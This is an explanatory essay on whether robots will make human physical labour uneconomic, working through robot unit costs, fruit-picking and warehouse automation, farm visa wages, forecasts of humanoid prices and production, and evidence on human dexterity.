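# Will robots make human physical labour uneconomic? The evidence from warehouses, farms and fruit picking

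## What it means for human labour to become uneconomic

Human labour becomes uneconomic when an employer can get the same work done for less without it. This has happened to particular jobs many times. Combine harvesters replaced the people who cut and threshed grain by hand, and forklifts replaced many of those who carried sacks. Robots could extend this to tasks that have always needed human eyes and hands, such as finding a ripe strawberry under a leaf or picking a tube of toothpaste out of a bin of mixed items.

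People disagree about what counts as a robot. *Economics of robots and automation in field crop production* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Huang and colleagues, 2019) quotes an industry definition of a robot as a manipulator that its owner can reprogram to move materials, parts or tools in a variety of tasks. For open fields, the paper adds that the machine must move about and make decisions, such as telling a crop plant from a weed, while people supervise but do none of the work directly. A buyer could set a general-purpose robot to many jobs by changing its software, unlike a machine built for one job, such as picking apples.

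Will robots do physical work so cheaply that employers have no reason to hire people for it? The three main answers are that robots will undercut nearly all physical labour, that people will stay worth hiring, and that the outcome will depend on wages, migration rules and imports.

### A task, a sector, or all physical work

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uneconomic", which people apply to things of very different size.

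Human labour becomes uneconomic in a single task when the robot's unit cost falls below the worker's. Unit cost is the full cost of getting one item picked, packed or moved, including fruit or goods lost in the process. Labour becomes uneconomic in a sector, such as strawberry growing or warehousing, when employers there stop hiring people for physical work. It becomes uneconomic across all physical work when the wage on offer falls below what people need to live on or will accept.

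Machines can take over a task while the sector keeps hiring. One example is Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, which Stroh (2026) describes in *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, a tour report in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. Wheeled robots there carry the shelves to employees, which removes most of the walking they would do in a typical warehouse. The building still has about 3,500 staff, because someone has to take the goods off the shelves once they arrive. Making a task cheaper can even increase hiring elsewhere in the building, if lower costs bring in more orders and each order still needs a person at some point.

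A whole sector can also stop hiring while physical work in general still pays. If strawberry growers never hired another picker, the people who would have picked could look for work in packing sheds, on building sites or in care homes, which might push down pay there. Labour as a whole would become uneconomic only if pay fell so far in so many places that the jobs were no longer worth taking.

The robot's unit cost puts a ceiling on what an employer will pay for a task. If a robot can pick a tray of fruit for $3, a person picks six trays an hour, and both lose the same share of fruit, a grower gains nothing by spending more than $18 an hour on that person. If the robot's cost drops to $1 a tray, the ceiling drops to $6 an hour. A grower might still be glad to hire people at $6 an hour, but few could live on that wage, and it is illegal in many places.

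Robots that are better than people at every task would not necessarily make human labour uneconomic. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less by doing that task than other producers would. A person can still have a comparative advantage in some task even if robots outperform them at everything, but this does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

### The unit-cost formula

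For a single task the comparison is mostly bookkeeping. The unit cost of a robot is

c = (A + M + E + S) / N + D

where A is the purchase price spread over the machine's working years, M is maintenance, E is energy, S is the pay of the people who supervise it, N is the number of units it handles in a year, and D is the value of what it misses or damages, per unit handled.

Most of this calculation comes from farm accounting. Iowa State University Extension's *Estimating Farm Machinery Costs* adds the costs of owning a machine, which arise whether or not it runs, to the costs of operating it, and divides the hourly total by the hourly work rate to get a cost per acre or per ton. According to the guide, people usually work 10 to 20 percent more hours than the machine does, because of travel and servicing, so counting only machine hours understates the cost of supervision. The loss term D matters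 much more for fruit picking than for ploughing, because a robot can cover a whole row and leave a good part of the crop on the plants.

A buyer pays for a robot once but uses it for years, so the purchase price needs to be converted into an annual cost. If a robot costs $200,000 and is worthless after five years, dividing the price by five gives $40,000 a year, but this leaves out interest on the money tied up. To include interest, accountants multiply the price by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Government of Ontario's *Budgeting farm machinery costs* (2025) gives the factor for five years at 5 percent as 0.231, so this robot costs $46,200 a year. If the owner could sell it for $50,000 at the end, the factor would apply only to the $150,000 of lost value. Adding 5 percent interest on the remaining $50,000 would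 give an annual cost of $37,150.

Using invented but not absurd numbers, suppose the robot that is worthless after five years picks 30,000 trays a season and costs $43,800 a year in maintenance, energy and supervision. With its annual capital cost included, the total is $90,000 a year, or $3.00 a tray. Missed and bruised fruit adds 40 cents, bringing the cost to $3.40 a tray. If hand picking costs $3.00 a tray all in, the grower should keep hiring pickers.

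Suppose instead that the grower can keep the same machine busy for twice as long, at 60,000 trays. Running costs double, but the $46,200 stays the same, so the unit cost falls to $2.63. The robot is now the cheaper option, with no improvement in its engineering. A machine's utilisation is the share of the year, or of its capacity, in which it does paid work. For expensive equipment with a short season, utilisation can decide which option is cheaper. The Government of Ontario gives the example of a grain combine with fixed costs of C$91,041 a year, which come to about C$45 an acre over 2,040 acres and about C$22 an acre over 4,080.

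Buyers often calculate the break-even price, the most they could pay for a robot and still earn the same profit as with hand labour. For the invented robot, it is about $148,000 at 30,000 trays and about $296,000 at 60,000. If the cost of hand picking rises by 10 percent, to $3.30 a tray, and the supervisor's pay stays the same, the break-even price at 30,000 trays rises by about a quarter, to $187,000. For a real case, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues cite work by Sørensen and colleagues on organic farming in Denmark, which assumed that a weeding robot cost €26,882 and calculated that a farmer could pay at most €40,000 for it.

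Most calculations of this kind are partial budgets. They count only the costs and revenues that the machine changes directly and hold everything else fixed, including wages and the price of the crop. Holding these fixed is reasonable for one farm buying one robot, but much less so for a whole sector, where thousands of purchases could change both wages and crop prices.

### How a robot picks fruit

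The fastest way to get fruit off a tree is to shake the trunk or a branch and catch what falls. This does not suit apples for the fresh market, because the fall bruises the fruit and the shaking can injure the tree (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot*). Bruised apples can still be used for juice, but supermarket shoppers will not choose them. Shaking also brings down unripe fruit along with the ripe. Fresh fruit therefore needs a selective harvester, which picks ripe pieces one at a time and leaves the rest.

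*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a recent example, an apple-picking robot that Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues built at Michigan State University with the US Department of Agriculture. The robot rides on a trailer behind a tractor. A human operator stops it at a tree, lets it pick, and moves it on.

At each stop, a fixed camera takes a colour picture and measures the distance to the surfaces in view. Software finds the apples in the picture, separates their pixels from those of the leaves and branches, and uses the distance readings to locate the centre of each apple in three dimensions. It then assigns the higher apples to an upper arm and the lower ones to a lower arm.

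Each arm is a hollow tube with a soft silicone cup at the end. A vacuum machine draws air through the tube, the apple sticks to the cup, and the tip rotates to break the stem. The cup can land up to 1.5 centimetres off centre and still hold, and pressure sensors detect whether it has gripped or lost an apple. The arm then swings aside and drops the apple on a foam-lined ramp, and conveyors carry it to a storage bin. Other crops need different grippers. The 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues mentions a suction cup and blade for sweet peppers, a clamp with built-in blades for citrus, and a soft gripper that drags and then turns a strawberry until it comes loose.

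Three measures connect a machine like this to the cost formula. Cycle time is how many seconds one arm needs to pick an item and be ready for the next, and it limits N. Two arms that each take eight seconds can pick at most one apple every four seconds. Picking efficiency is the share of the ripe fruit on the plant that the robot removes. Packout rate is the share of the picked fruit that is good enough to sell fresh. D rises when either share is low.

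Developers often report the share of attempts that succeed, which is easy to mistake for picking efficiency. A robot that can reach only half the ripe apples on a tree and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts has a picking efficiency of 40 percent. A worker has to pick the remaining 60 percent, or the grower loses them.

### The jobs in a warehouse

The goods in an online order go through six kinds of work between arriving at a warehouse on one truck and leaving on another. A robot would have to handle quite different things from one kind of work to the next.

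| Job | What it involves | What a robot must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Unloading trailers onto conveyors or pallets | Mostly cartons and pallets |
| Stowing | Putting individual goods on shelves | Varied objects |
| Picking | Taking ordered goods off shelves | Varied objects |
| Packing | Putting goods into boxes or bags | Varied objects |
| Sorting | Sending bins and parcels to the right place | Containers |
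| Loading | Stacking parcels in trailers | Containers of mixed sizes |

Containers are easier for robots to handle than individual items because the warehouse can choose its containers. A plastic bin has known dimensions, a flat base and a place to grip, so a machine can move it without any information about what is inside. In stowing and picking, the next item may be a soft toy, a glass jar or a loose bag of screws, half hidden behind something else, and the robot has to grip it without dropping or crushing it. Receiving goods is somewhere in between in difficulty. According to Amazon, goods at its warehouses either come off the trailer by forklift or go onto pallets by hand, and the forklift only works for goods already on pallets.

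The division of labour in Kent follows this line fairly closely. Staff unload trucks onto a conveyor belt and stow the goods on mobile shelves. Robots carry the shelves inside a fenced area, where employees called floor monitors restart stalled robots and clear obstructions. At the picking stations, a projector lights up the part of the shelf where the item lies, and a person reaches in and moves it to a bin. The bins then follow automated routes to packing, where a machine can measure a single item and cut wrapping to fit. People pack orders of several items by hand, using a system that tells them which box to use. Employees also take the finished parcels to the dock to be loaded onto trailers.

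### Pay, seasons and visas

Many harvest workers earn a piece rate, which is pay per tray, bin or item instead of per hour. This is already close to a unit cost. A slow picker costs the grower no more per tray than a fast one, at least until an hourly minimum applies and the employer has to make up the difference.

Demand for this labour is seasonal. A crop ripens over a few weeks, and warehouse work peaks before Christmas. *Inside Amazon's Goodyear fulfillment center as thousands of workers prepare* (Kristianto, 2026) describes an Arizona site getting ready for hundreds of thousands of orders a day. An employer can hire workers for the peak and stop paying them when it ends, whereas a robot's owner bears its fixed costs all year.

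American farms do much of their seasonal hiring through the H-2A visa, which covered a record 398,258 positions in fiscal 2025, according to Wallace (2026), in *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*. The Congressional Research Service's *Concise History of Wage Regulations for the H-2A Agricultural Worker Visa* (2026) sets out the terms. The number of visas is not capped, but an employer must first show that too few US workers are available and that the hiring will not harm the pay and conditions of people in similar jobs. The employer must also provide housing and transport, and pay the highest of several rates, including the state minimum wage, the prevailing local hourly wage or piece rate, and a special hourly minimum that the Labor Department sets for the programme.

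The department adopted a new method for setting that special minimum in October 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *New Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* explains that the method sets rates at two skill levels and deducts the estimated value of the housing. In California the minimum fell from $19.97 an hour to $16.90, which lowers the wage cost of a tray from $3.33 to $2.82 for someone who picks six trays an hour. In August 2026 a federal court ruled the method unlawful but left the rates in place for the time being, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026). The department has until December 30 to replace the method. If it misses that date, Wallace reports, pay returns to the earlier formula.

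### Layoffs and avoided hiring

Displacement is a fall in the work available to people because a machine does it. The familiar form is the layoff, in which an employer buys a machine and dismisses the people who did its job. The other form is avoided hiring, in which no one is dismissed but machines do work that a growing employer would otherwise have hired people to do. If a warehouse with 1,000 workers doubles its volume, it might need 1,000 more people without new machines but only 400 with them. Its headcount would then rise by 40 percent, but it would employ 600 fewer people than it would have without the machines.

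Avoided hiring is harder to measure than layoffs, which are recorded in payrolls and official notices. It leaves no such record, so measuring it requires an estimate of how many people the employer would otherwise have hired. Seasonal farm work makes this harder still, because contracts expire each season and a grower can employ fewer people without dismissing anyone. For example, a grower might recruit 100 pickers one summer, buy robots over the winter and recruit 60 pickers the next summer.

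## The case that robots will undercut human labour

People who expect robots to undercut nearly all physical labour argue mainly from cost. A robot consists of metal, motors, batteries and sensors, which factories already make cheaply, but machines have lacked the intelligence to do varied work. They argue that if AI supplies that intelligence for next to nothing, a machine that works day and night will cost far less than a person who works forty hours a week. Those who have published calculations mostly use humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, because a humanoid could take over an existing job without anyone rebuilding the workplace, but they do not expect all robots to keep that shape.

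### What an hour of robot work might cost

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated the hourly cost of a humanoid robot able to do many human physical jobs in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025). He started from a price of about $100,000 and world output of perhaps 10,000 robots a year. He assumed that each doubling of production would cut the price by 20 percent, which is about the rate for solar power and within the 5 to 40 percent range estimated for other industries. A thousandfold increase in output, or about ten doublings, would then reduce the price to about $10,700, which Todd rounded to $10,000, around the cost of making a car.

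A humanoid needs about a tenth of the material in a car, so Todd thought the cost might eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubled that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. He then assumed each robot would work around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours.

| Cost per hour of work | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
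| Maintenance, at a third of the purchase price a year | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity, 0.3 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing, after six years of falling costs | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.20 |

Computing is by far the largest cost at first. Todd estimated that a robot might process 180,000 tokens (the fragments of text or images that AI models work on) an hour, which would have cost about $10 with OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. At that rate, the $10,000 robot costs nearly $11 an hour. Todd gets the one cent in the table by assuming that AI models become three times more efficient every year.

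The 20 percent matters less than one might expect, because almost any plausible purchase price is small when spread over 26,000 hours of work. If costs fell by only 5 percent per doubling, the robot would cost about $60,000 after a thousandfold increase, but its hourly cost would be only about $4.60. Todd left out interest on the purchase price, but at 5 percent a year it would add only four cents an hour to the cost of the $10,000 robot.

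Todd's estimate includes the purchase price, maintenance and energy costs from the unit-cost formula, and adds the cost of computing. It sets supervisors' pay and the value of missed or damaged goods at zero, and Todd assumes that the robot handles as many items an hour as a person.

Hardware prices have since fallen, which supports Todd's case. Unitree, a Chinese company and the largest maker of humanoids, sold five in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan each and 410 in 2024 at an average of 260,700 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that the average fell to 167,600 yuan, about $23,000, in the first three quarters of 2025. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of 868 million yuan from more than 5,500 humanoids,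 and a gross margin of 60 percent in the company's core business. If the margin on humanoids is the same, an average one costs about 63,000 yuan ($9,000) to make, which is below Todd's $10,000.

However, these robots differ from those in Todd's scenario. Part of the price fall came from a switch to smaller models. Gasgoo lists universities and research institutes as the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids, and a laboratory that buys a robot for experiments is not weighing its price against a worker's wages.

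### From remote work to physical work

Cheap robot bodies are of little use to an employer unless something can control them well enough. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI built for other purposes will provide that control. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close to that, and examines what would follow if they got there.

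Binder's central claim is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering call for spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and he argues that these are most of the skills needed to run a machine. As signs of progress, he points out that language models can already provide high-level control of robot arms and drones, and that training on recordings of people steering robots by remote control is producing movement fine enough to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

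He also argues that hardware does not hold robots back. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld using split-hook prostheses with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Once machines do the work, a factory can also redesign the job around them, for instance by fixing a tool directly to the arm instead of giving the robot a hand to hold it.

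This is good evidence that a crude machine under skilled control can do skilled work, but weaker evidence about cost. Binder himself writes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so remotely controlled machines were apparently uneconomic elsewhere. Part of the reason was the operator's pay, which AI would remove. If the rest was slowness, better AI would help only to the extent that the control, rather than the machine, was slow.

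The best-known figure in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) is a six-week payback time for a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. The robot repays its price after 1,000 hours of work, which takes six weeks around the clock. Over a year of 8,760 hours, it does about $260,000 worth of work. A full-time employee works around 2,000 hours a year, so one robot replaces about four people. Binder calls this conservative because it leaves out benefits, breaks and management, which all make an hour of human work cost more than the wage.

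The $30,000 is an estimate for mass production, based on how similar the parts are to a car's and on Tesla's reported aim of selling its Optimus humanoid for $20,000. The argument would still hold at a much higher price. At $300,000, the robot would need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of constant work, to pay for itself.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) puts the combined cost of robots and computing at roughly 8 percent of the wage they replace, or $2.40 for a $30 hour. The computing is bought separately from the robots. By Binder's central estimate, $425,000 of data-centre equipment provides enough computing for robots to do the work of about 130 full-time workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. This figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the true value were a hundred times the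 central estimate, the equipment would cost about $330,000 per worker, which would take years to recoup. Binder expects any such excess to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### More work for people at first

Even so, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that capable AI will at first tend to raise demand for human physical labour. Their Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as rough, divides the growth of physical production into three stages.

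Davidson and Hadshar call the opening stage AI-directed human labour. In this stage, AI has taken over office work, but robots are not yet good enough to replace manual workers, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI monitors their work and advises them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and their firms about three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes could raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. They think manual wages might rise at this stage, although the influx of new workers makes that less certain.

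Autonomous robot factories come next. Robots do a growing share of the work, and people keep only the tasks in which they have a strong comparative advantage. Eventually robots outperform the best human workers at everything, including building more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Production has stopped using human labour long before then.

Binder reaches a similar view of the early years for different reasons. If AGI arrived today, he argues, investors would rush to build robots and automated factories, bidding against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would start up again. He thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom.

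The boom could last for some time, because robots take time to build. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the American economy after full automation, with the number of robots passing 20 million around the fourth year. If each robot does the work of four people, they would do the work of 80 million, but Todd counts billions of people in physical jobs.

Todd hopes for a faster start. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing some 135 billion kilograms, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car plants switched to robots and produced half their present output by weight, they could make close to a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Without the car plants, output that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

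*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a more detailed study of the supply chain for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025. Parts limit production as well as factories. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the present supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Todd's thousandfold increase, to 10 million a year, is at the top of that range. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human management and leave out robots that build robots, so AI could make production grow faster. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between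 a working prototype and 100 million or more cost-effective robots.

Scarcity also raises the price employers pay for robots. In a reply to a reader of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd expected early profit margins of 90 to 99 percent. At 90 percent, a robot that costs $10,000 to make sells for $100,000. While robots are scarce, makers can charge nearly as much as each one saves the buyer, so a grower or warehouse operator would have only a slight reason to prefer the machine. Robots would push wages down later, as output grew and competition cut the margins. Rising demand for fruit pickers over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against the view that robots will undercut human labour.

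### How much rests on the assumptions

The case depends mainly on the premise that a robot can fully take a person's place. Todd assumes this, and adds that early robots will probably be "janky", which would lower demand, though he notes that warehouse robots do not need human dexterity. Davidson and Hadshar assume it when they calculate that a $100,000 robot, working three shifts at twice the average worker's productivity, does $240,000 of work a year and repays its price in five months. Binder assumes AGI and argues that it would lead to capable robots, but he takes it that advanced AI would readily close the remaining gaps in dexterity. He accepts that full automation may never happen, and says that whether it does is a question about technology, not economics.

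All of them also assume near-constant use, rather than arguing for it. They do argue that mass production makes robots cheap, that computing costs keep falling and that production can grow fast. Davidson and Hadshar raise their five-month estimate to about a year, but for reasons that concern the whole economy, such as the need to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones. An employer who buys one robot does not face those costs.

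An illustration shows how much Binder's six-week figure depends on the two assumed premises. It keeps his $30,000 robot and $30 wage and changes only the working conditions, using invented values. In the supervised cases, one person paid $30 an hour looks after four robots, which adds $7.50 an hour to the cost of running each robot. A robot working at half human speed replaces only $15 of labour an hour.

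| Working conditions | Saving per robot-hour | Hours to repay | Around the clock | Single shifts, 2,000 hours a year | Harvest seasons of 900 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, no supervisor | $30.00 | 1,000 | 6 weeks | 6 months | 1.1 |
| Human speed, supervised | $22.50 | 1,333 | 8 weeks | 8 months | 1.5 |
| Half speed, no supervisor | $15.00 | 2,000 | 12 weeks | 1 year | 2.2 |
| Half speed, supervised | $7.50 | 4,000 | 24 weeks | 2 years | 4.4 |

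The slow, supervised robot could still be profitable in a factory or warehouse that runs day and night. A fruit grower would need more than four harvests to recover the price of the same machine, not counting interest, computing or bruised fruit. Maintenance at Todd's rate, about $1.14 per hour of use, would raise that to more than five. A general-purpose robot could pay for itself sooner by doing other jobs between harvests, if the grower or a contractor had enough of them.

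Assuming half of human speed is also optimistic for today's robots. Rivière and Denain found in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they argue that a 20-hour day makes up for it. Longer days help repay the purchase price sooner, but the supervisor has to be paid for every extra hour. At a third of human speed, the supervised robot saves $2.50 an hour and needs 12,000 hours to repay its price.

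A cheaper robot helps a grower only if each hour of its work saves money. At Todd's $10,000, the half-speed supervised robot would repay its price in about a season and a half. At a quarter of human speed, it replaces $7.50 of labour an hour and needs $7.50 of supervision, so a grower would gain nothing from it even if it were free. AI that could also do the supervisor's job would remove that obstacle, so Binder's argument about remote work matters more to this case than any forecast of hardware prices.

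## The case that people will stay worth hiring

Supervising a slow robot is a job for a person, even if the supervisor's pay makes the robot unprofitable. Many growers, social scientists and robot builders expect physical work to still need people as machines improve. They argue that farms and warehouses vary, so someone has to adapt each machine to its site. People also have to handle the cases a robot cannot, and the workers it frees can move to other tasks. Robotics sceptics add that machines still have very little sense of touch.

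Predictions of the end of farm labour have failed before. Philip Martin (2024), in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, describes a three-volume study for the US Department of Labor, which Cargill and Rossmiller published in 1970. The researchers concluded that most efforts to mechanise would succeed and that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade, and they urged the government to train those workers for other jobs. Fifty-five years later, H-2A hiring reached a record. But the machines of 1970 had nothing like the computer vision that lets robots find an apple in a picture today, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about current robots.

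### Interviews on 16 fruit farms

M. Anne Visser of the University of California, Davis, led a three-year study of work on fruit farms that had adopted automation. Her team conducted 165 interviews across 16 fruit-tree operations in California and Washington, and published the results in *New Technology, Work and Employment*. In *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*, a summary written for the university, Amy Quinton (2026) reports that automation changed how people did the work but did not displace them, and that the farms still needed human knowledge.

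Interviews are well suited to the second and third of those findings, because about ten conversations per farm can reveal skills that a cost model leaves out. A partial budget, for example, includes the supervisor's wage but not the value of knowing which corner of an orchard ripens early.

Interviews at farms that adopted machines are a poor way to find out whether anyone lost work, because they cannot detect avoided hiring. If a farm buys a machine, plants more trees and keeps its 80 seasonal workers, everyone there can truthfully say that the machine replaced no one, even if the farm would otherwise have hired 20 more. The interviews also miss job cuts at neighbouring farms that lost sales to the adopters. A better test would compare hours of labour per tonne of fruit, before and after the machines arrived, on farms that adopted them and on similar farms that did not.

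The answer also depends on what the machines do. Drew Ketelsen, the farm manager at HMC Farms in California's Central Valley, holds much the same view as Visser's team. In Marketplace's *California farmers reshape agriculture with cutting edge tech* (2025), he described new technology as a source of better-paid and more interesting jobs, not a replacement for workers. HMC has tried sensors that help predict when fruit will be ready to harvest, and has worked on flying drones that pick fruit from the tree. Sensors and fruit-counting cameras leave all the picking to people, while picking drones take over some of it. Farms that have bought only sensors or cameras therefore provide little evidence about how picking drones would affect jobs.

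Visser's wider project aims to cover immediate, mid-range and long-term effects on farm labour, according to UC Davis' *Labor, Automation, and AgTech*. Three years of interviews provide evidence mainly about the immediate effects.

The new jobs may also go to different people. Tim Bucher, who runs the farm technology company Agtonomy, said in The Packer's *What Does the Future Hold for Labor in an Ag Tech World?* that some customers who struggle to find tractor drivers now advertise for technology operators with video game experience. Bucher sells the technology, so he has reason to make the change sound attractive, but even on his account a tractor driver in his fifties might not get one of these jobs.

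### Fitting the orchard to the machine

A robot that works well in one orchard may do badly in the next. In older orchards with irregular trees, much of the fruit hangs deep in the canopy, behind branches and other fruit. The thickness of these canopies is the main difficulty they pose for machines, according to Choices Magazine (2025), a journal of the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association. Growers can instead train trees into a fruiting wall, a flat, upright canopy often no more than two feet deep and generally under 12 feet tall. Washington State University (2025) also treats orchard design as critical to automated harvesting.

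Some growers have started preparing for robots before they arrive. Katharine Legun and Burch studied apple growers' expectations of robots and connect those expectations with changes to land, work and institutions. At an International Fruit Tree Association conference in Fresno, growers and nursery managers from the United States and New Zealand discussed redesigning whole operations around autonomous tools, according to Growing Produce's *Ways More Fruit Growers Are Bringing Automation to the Table*.

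Preparing an orchard for picking robots takes labour. A fruiting wall needs meticulous pruning and training, and pruning is also hard to automate, so for now a grower who wants robots to pick may need people to prune more carefully. A pruning robot has to build a three-dimensional model of the tree, work out where to cut, and guide an arm to each cut. According to Choices Magazine, changes in light and background and differences in the size and type of branches often interfere with the modelling, though deep learning has improved the results.

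But replanting an orchard as flat fruiting walls of the same depth also reduces the variation between rows, so the next robot needs less adjusting. The walls make human pickers more productive too, so a grower who plants them may need fewer pickers even without robots.

How long the adapting lasts depends on how much the employer controls the site. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck for robots outside narrow, fixed tasks to be transferring a skill to new objects or places, which they found developers rarely demonstrate. They add that some warehouses and factories can do without such transfer, because the owner can design the building around the machine. Construction sites change constantly and cannot be arranged this way. An orchard falls between the two, since the grower can choose the shape of the trees but not the weather or the light.

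### The work a robot leaves behind

Nearly every robot misses, drops or cannot attempt some items. People who expect human labour to last often point to this leftover work. The number of jobs it supports depends on how many items are left and how quickly workers can handle them.

The labour still needed, as a share of what the task took before, is

L = h × k + u

where h is the share of items left to people, k is how long each of those takes compared with an ordinary item, and u is the time spent supervising and adapting the machines, as a share of the original labour. The leftovers usually take longer than average. A picker who follows a robot has to walk the whole row for a few apples, mostly the awkward ones.

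The table starts from a task that used to take 100 hours. Its two invented assumptions are that each leftover item takes twice as long as an ordinary one and that supervision and adaptation take 10 hours.

| Share handled by the robot | Hours on leftovers | Supervising and adapting | Total hours | Output needed to restore 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 10 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 times |
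| 99% | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8.3 times |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 9.8 times |

A robot that picks 60 percent of the fruit saves hardly any labour, because people still have to work every row to pick the rest. At 90 percent, it saves more than two-thirds of the labour. Above 99 percent, the remaining fruit barely matters, and the number of jobs depends on how many machines one person can look after and how often the machines need adapting. Human knowledge may still be indispensable then, but a few people could supply it for a great many robots.

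Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the picking and unloading robots in commercial use in warehouses are over 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. But as with success rates in fruit picking, that figure covers only the items a robot attempts, and people still pick the items that warehouses don't give to robots.

The last column is relevant to the claim that freed workers move to other tasks. A warehouse can keep some of them if lower costs bring in enough extra orders. An apple grower is less able to expand, because shoppers are unlikely to eat three times as many apples when the price falls a little.

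When a robot frees workers on a farm that is short of them, the grower can give them other work straight away, without having to sell more than planned. Washington State University reports chronic labour shortages during peak periods, when even a short delay can lower the quality of the fruit and a long one can mean losing the crop. A robot may let the existing crew there finish on time without anyone losing a job. This would help explain why people at farms that adopt robots see so little displacement. The effect would end once the farm had enough robots to cover the shortage, and the shortage itself might disappear if the farm paid higher wages.

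### Touch and dexterity

The remainder would stay large if robots could not learn to use their hands. Rodney Brooks makes the best-known argument that they won't, at least with current methods, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks led a robotics group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots to factories. He now works at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when, in their view, humanoids will soon take most jobs. He therefore has a commercial stake in the dispute, as do the humanoid companies.

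Tesla and Figure, two companies that make humanoid robots, planned to train them on video of people using their hands, hoping to repeat machine learning's success with speech, images and language. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields already knew how to prepare the data. Speech recognition drew on telephone research into which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image recognition used a network structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store language. No one has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so training on video leaves out much of what a hand does.

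Brooks cites work by Roland Johansson at Umeå University as evidence that touch matters. In one of Johansson's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and needs about four times as long. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks calls the idea that humanoids could soon replace people at manual work "pure fantasy thinking", and he concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

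The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life, and a machine that never had any might learn to use other signals. A reader made this point in the comments, suggesting infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors. Brooks replied that he didn't object to those, only to the belief that ordinary cameras would be enough. The woman also did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth buying if it needed no supervisor.

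Brooks's argument faced a harder test from tasks he had cited himself. Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, had proposed 15 everyday challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and cleaning a greasy pan, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with cameras and simple grippers, Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had thought that using the key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but the software can infer force from how the fingers and objects bend, as seen by a camera on the robot's wrist.

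Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. The full system succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average, though the company had not tried to maximise that rate. A comparison model without the company's earlier training on robot data never succeeded. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

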